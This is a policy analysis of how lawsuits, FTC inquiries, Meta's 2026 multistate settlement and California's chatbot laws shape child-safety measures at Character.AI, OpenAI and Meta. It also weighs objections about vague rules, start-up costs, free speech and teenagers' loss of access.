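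The incentive weakens if the company is poor or few families sue. A company with $50 million can't lose more than that, so the same safeguard saves it an expected $2.5 million, half the safeguard's cost. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. If only one in five families with a good case goes to court, the safeguard saves even the rich company just $2 million, so the company has no financial reason to add it.

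### What the lawsuits and investigations changed

Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI tested whether a family could hold a chatbot company liable. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of it. She declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She let Garcia pursue product-liability claims about the app's design but not about the ideas its characters expressed, and she kept Google as a defendant. She did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused the death of Garcia's son.

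Website operators also commonly defend themselves with Section 230, a federal law that generally protects them from liability for what other people post. Stan (2026) reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that courts have rejected this defence for chatbots. Chatbot companies therefore face a more serious threat of liability than early social networks did.

The table shows what followed each of the main actions. A change that came after a lawsuit may have had other causes too.

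| Action | Change to the product | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia sues Character.AI, October 2024 | Crisis pop-up and other measures for teenagers | Announced the day news of the suit broke |
| Judge lets Garcia's case proceed, May 2025 | None directly; the ban on open-ended chat came later, amid other pressures | Five months to the announcement |
| The Raines sue OpenAI, August 2025 | Parental controls | About a month |
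| FTC orders seven companies to answer questions, September 2025 | Probably contributed to Character.AI's ban | Seven weeks to the announcement |
| Garcia and other families settle, January 2026 | None made public | 15 months after Garcia sued |
| Kentucky sues Character.AI, January 2026 | None clearly traceable to the suit | 11 months by December 2026 |
| Pennsylvania sues Character.AI, May 2026 | None clearly traceable to the suit | Seven months by December 2026 |
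| Florida, then eight more states, sue OpenAI, June and October 2026 | None clearly traceable to the suits | Six months and under two months by December 2026 |

Companies made their quickest changes when a suit became public, long before any court ruling. This supports defenders of the approach, since the threat alone was enough to make companies act. But the companies also chose what to change, and their first changes were modest. Garcia's victory in May did not immediately make Character.AI more cautious, either. Within two months, its new chief executive was talking about a less overbearing safety filter.

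The FTC issued its orders under a power that lets it demand information from companies without accusing them of breaking the law. The orders required companies to answer questions but not to change anything, and the public may wait years to learn anything from them. The agency sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its findings in September 2024.

State lawsuits have been slower to show results. The Pennsylvania governor's administration sued Character.AI over a chatbot that allegedly presented itself as a licensed medical professional. Five months later, the attorneys general in the bankruptcy case were still asking any buyer to remove such characters, so the suit had apparently not ended the practice.

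Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI. According to Stan, its complaint alleges that ChatGPT is a dangerous product that contributed to mass shootings and drove users to suicide, and it seeks to hold chief executive Sam Altman personally liable. Eight more states sued on 14 October, alleging that OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states. It launched ChatGPT for Teens 11 weeks after Florida sued, but the lawsuit deserves little of the credit because OpenAI had been adding protections for teenagers since the previous autumn.

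### Where lawsuits fall short

A family can usually sue for damages only after someone has been hurt. The threat of a suit may still prevent later injuries, but that doesn't help the first family.

The family then has to show that the chatbot's design was a substantial cause of the harm, which is difficult when a child was already depressed or had trouble at school. Research on teenagers in general cannot show what caused one child's death, so a jury would have to rely on the chatbot conversations, medical records and testimony from people who knew the child.

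A state that sues for deception avoids much of this difficulty, because it has to prove that the company misled people about safety, not that a chatbot caused a death. This may explain why the eight states concentrated on what OpenAI had told the public. But as with other deception claims, the company may only have to change what it says.

Lawsuits also do little about small harms. If a chatbot keeps a 13-year-old up an hour late every night, few lawyers would take the case, even if the same thing is happening to 100,000 other children. A regulator can act on such a pattern without finding a child harmed badly enough to justify a trial.

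Most cases settle, and the public then learns much less. Garcia and the other families did not publish their terms with Character.AI and Google, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies promised any safeguards. The families had every right to settle, but doing so ended the chance that an appeals court would rule in their case on whether a chatbot's output is protected speech, which legislators and companies need to know.

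Character.AI's bankruptcy shows what happens to lawsuits when the defendant runs out of money. Filing for Chapter 11 automatically pauses private lawsuits against the company. A state can usually continue a case that enforces its safety laws, but it must collect any money through the bankruptcy court like other creditors. The two sales announced in December total about $52 million before costs, and all creditors must share what remains. The buyer would owe families nothing for earlier conversations.

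Insurance or a richer co-defendant, such as Google in Garcia's case, can help compensate an injured family. But a small developer with neither could close its app and leave the family with a judgment that nobody will ever pay.

### What came out in court

Unlike company-led safety, lawsuits can force a company to hand over emails and internal research that it would never publish. This happens in discovery, the stage before trial when each side must give the other relevant documents. The states that sued Meta over Facebook and Instagram relied heavily on such material, according to EPIC, an American privacy group. EPIC says the material showed that Meta understood the risks its design choices posed to minors.

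An auditor might find that a filter fails too often. Discovery in a lawsuit can also turn up the message in which a manager decided not to fix it. That message can matter a great deal to a jury, and legislators can learn from it whether the company was unaware of the problem or didn't care.

Such information can also come out without a lawsuit. Reuters obtained Meta's chatbot guidelines, and Australia's eSafety learned about staffing at Nomi and Chub AI by sending legal notices. But a journalist needs a leak, and a regulator has to know what to ask. Plaintiffs' lawyers can request whole categories of documents and take sworn testimony from the people who wrote them.

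Disclosure can still be slow. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, but its attorney general did not release previously redacted parts of the complaint until October. A settlement can also cut disclosure short. The states' trial against Meta began on 18 August 2026 and was expected to last through October, but Meta settled after eight days, before the rest of the evidence was heard. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes James Steyer, the chief executive of Common Sense Media, as saying that "devastating evidence" emerging at the trial had helped persuade Meta to settle.

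### Meta's settlement as a middle form

A settlement can require a company to change its practices as well as pay the plaintiffs. If the parties ask a judge to enter it as a consent judgment, its terms become a court order, and a company that breaks them can be held in contempt. The company agrees to these terms, as it would to a voluntary safety policy, but it can't withdraw them on its own.

Meta's August 2026 agreement with the states is the largest example involving children. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, the states filed their complaint on 24 October 2023 and negotiated for more than two years, and the court entered the judgment on 26 August 2026, 34 months after the filing. Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

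The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the settlement's main terms. Users under 18 get two hours a day by default and no access between midnight and 6am, and only a parent can lift either limit. Meta must also hide like counts from these users, ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery and answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. It must improve its age checks, and the order bars it from misleading the public about its safety features.

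The settlement provides for an independent auditor who will have broad access to Meta's information, report regularly and be free to take concerns to the attorneys general. Fortune (2026) reports that the appointment lasts five years. Judged by the elements of a useful audit, the arrangement is strong because the auditor has a written standard to apply and access inside the company, and a court can enforce the terms. The six-hour rule is precise enough for two auditors to agree on whether Meta has followed it. California's announcement doesn't specify who will choose the auditor or whether the reports will be public.

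None of the terms it lists mentions chatbots. The New Mexico court order on romantic role-play does cover them, but it has no monitor. These differences help explain why two attorneys general judged the settlement so differently. Colorado's Phil Weiser called its terms "well beyond what any court has ordered or is likely to order", as quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Meta Forced to Make Massive Changes Limiting How Minors Can Use Instagram*. New Mexico's Raúl Torrez thought the settlement was weaker than what his own state had won.

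A settlement also binds only the company that signs it. Meta asked TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same limits, and said the protections would be truly effective only if its rivals joined in (Meta, 2026). The agreement tries to address this by tightening the limits if rivals accept similar terms. The daily limit would fall to one hour and the nighttime block would grow to nine hours. Wilkins reports that the time limit would then last ten years instead of five.

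Meta will pay the states up to $17.1 billion over ten years, but EPIC notes that about 30% of that, or roughly $5 billion, depends on TikTok and YouTube adopting matching restrictions. This condition suggests Meta was seriously worried about losing teenagers to its rivals, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each company can be left to raise its own standards. A separate agreement with Texas brings the possible total to about $18 billion, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

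Critics disagree about whether the settlement terms are good for children. Techdirt's *Meta’s $17 Billion Settlement Is A Bad Deal For Teens* (2026) objects that the terms build age checks into the platforms, to the detriment of every user. Lawyers negotiated the terms in private, so the public had no chance to testify on them or amend them, as it would have had with a bill.

Steyer concluded that "the prospect of paying real money works". It worked on Meta, but under unusual conditions. Dozens of states had sued together, they had years of internal documents, and Meta could have faced as much as $200 billion in penalties, according to a Reuters report that Wilkins cites. Meta also had the money to pay. States tried to negotiate terms with Character.AI too, but had not reached an agreement when it filed for bankruptcy. Settlements are a good way to bind large companies that have already done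 harm, but they are poorly suited to reaching an app made by two people.

### Vague rules, start-ups and overlapping duties

The third premise is that mandates have their own drawbacks. Industry groups raised most of these in objecting to the June 2026 version of SB 1119, the bill that became Adam's Law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarised their objections.

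A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce said the vague standard of severe psychological harm to "a reasonable child" was nearly impossible to interpret, because children differ so much in age and resilience. It also feared that a ban on attempts to "diagnose or treat" a child would catch ordinary conversations. A chatbot that tells a 14-year-old with a headache to drink water might count as doing either. ITIF adds that companies facing a vague duty to prevent harm may protect themselves by blocking useful material on suicide, eating disorders or sexuality.

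These are reasonable concerns about drafting, but they don't favour lawsuits over mandates. Negligence law requires companies to take reasonable care, which is at least as vague, and a company may not find out what that meant until a jury decides. Courts have also long judged a child's own carelessness by how a reasonable child would behave. On sycophancy, the coalition itself asked legislators to prohibit specific, identifiable conduct instead. That would be a more detailed mandate, and the final law moved some way towards it by listing forbidden behaviour.

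Supporters and opponents draw different conclusions from what appears to be the same *Science* study on sycophancy. ITIF cites it as proof that users prefer affirming chatbots even when the advice is bad, and argues that removing this trait would take away what many people use chatbots for. The Assembly committee cites the finding that a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. Both findings can be true, but people's preference for a product is weak evidence that it is good for them, particularly for 13-year-olds.

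The American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups and developers, argued that yearly risk assessments and audits would cost small companies disproportionately. The available figures support this argument. The cheapest audit that Brundage and colleagues describe, at $300,000, would equal about 250 years of Seewa AI's reported revenue. For a company at the final law's $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of one year's revenue. Legislators largely accepted the argument when they exempted smaller companies from audits until 2032. The drawback of the exemption is that an app is no safer for children when its developer has little money.

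TechNet's main complaint about the June bill was that it overlapped with SB 243. A company might have had to follow two rules on reminders, two crisis protocols and two definitions of sexual material, and face three kinds of enforcement over one conversation. This criticism was sound. The final law removes much of the overlap, although two crisis protocols remain.

TechNet also argued that SB 243 was too new for anyone to know whether it was working. Common Sense Media's institute has since provided a little evidence. In 2026 tests, with SB 243 in force, it found that ChatGPT often left out a crisis hotline when reviewers thought one was needed. The finding weakens the case for waiting, although it doesn't prove a breach, because the reviewers' standard may have been stricter than the statute's.

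TechNet and the Chamber's coalition both doubted that the benefits of audits would justify the burden. The coalition said Europe's rules had led to a continuous loop of auditing. Europe's record supports part of the criticism, since some auditors accepted companies' own definitions and X declined to follow some recommendations. But no study appears to compare children's safety on audited and unaudited chatbots. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, which supported the bill, replied that companies had profited while users suffered "without consequence". It also argued that strict defaults help parents who cannot keep up with every new control.

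### Free speech

ITIF thinks government restrictions on what chatbots may discuss with minors likely violate the First Amendment's protection of speech. It asks, for example, whether a conversation about sexual orientation counts as a "sexual conversation". A cautious company might block such conversations, which would especially hurt gay teenagers who have nobody else to ask.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argues that a chatbot has no free-speech rights of its own. Its analysis draws on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case in which the majority generally protected social media companies' editorial choices, including those carried out through algorithms. Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested in a separate opinion that this protection may weaken as software makes more of the decisions itself. A language model composes sentences that no employee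 chose, so on this view there may be no human speaker whose rights a rule would violate.

That answer works better for some rules than for others. The more closely a company shapes its chatbot's replies, the more plausibly it can claim them as its own expression, and OpenAI has published detailed principles on how ChatGPT should talk to teenagers. The committee acknowledges this difficulty. Users also have a right to receive information, and Judge Conway accepted in Garcia's case that Character.AI could assert its users' rights.

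The committee's staff also argue that the bill mostly targets content that an adult could be held liable for saying to a child. This argument is convincing for sexual solicitation or encouragement of self-harm, but less so for flattery, since an adult who praises a child too much breaks no law.

Lawsuits raise First Amendment problems too, because an award of damages for something a chatbot wrote can restrict speech much as a statute does. Character.AI raised a First Amendment defence for this reason. Anyone who prefers liability to mandates on free-speech grounds has to explain why a jury's judgement after the event is safer for speech than a rule that companies can read in advance.

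### What teenagers could lose

Chatbots are often free and are available at night, when counsellors are not. ITIF cites a study in which one in eight adolescents used them for mental health advice. ITIF argues that bans and time limits would cut some teenagers off from this support, and that storing their conversations for parents to read could endanger those with hostile parents. Older teenagers may also need some privacy to work out who they are.

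Teenagers' demand for help from chatbots does not show that the help is good, and the clinicians who tested chatbots in 2025 and 2026 found serious failures in these conversations. Still, a teenager without a chatbot may get no help, so supporters of a law should count lost access as a drawback. They could reply that Adam's Law lets teenagers keep using chatbots and parents extend the time limits.

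Character.AI closed open-ended chat to minors without a mandate, while several families were suing it. This is the largest loss of access so far. A company that fears an unpredictable jury may well decide that excluding teenagers is the safest choice. Clear rules on what it must do could give it more confidence to let them in.
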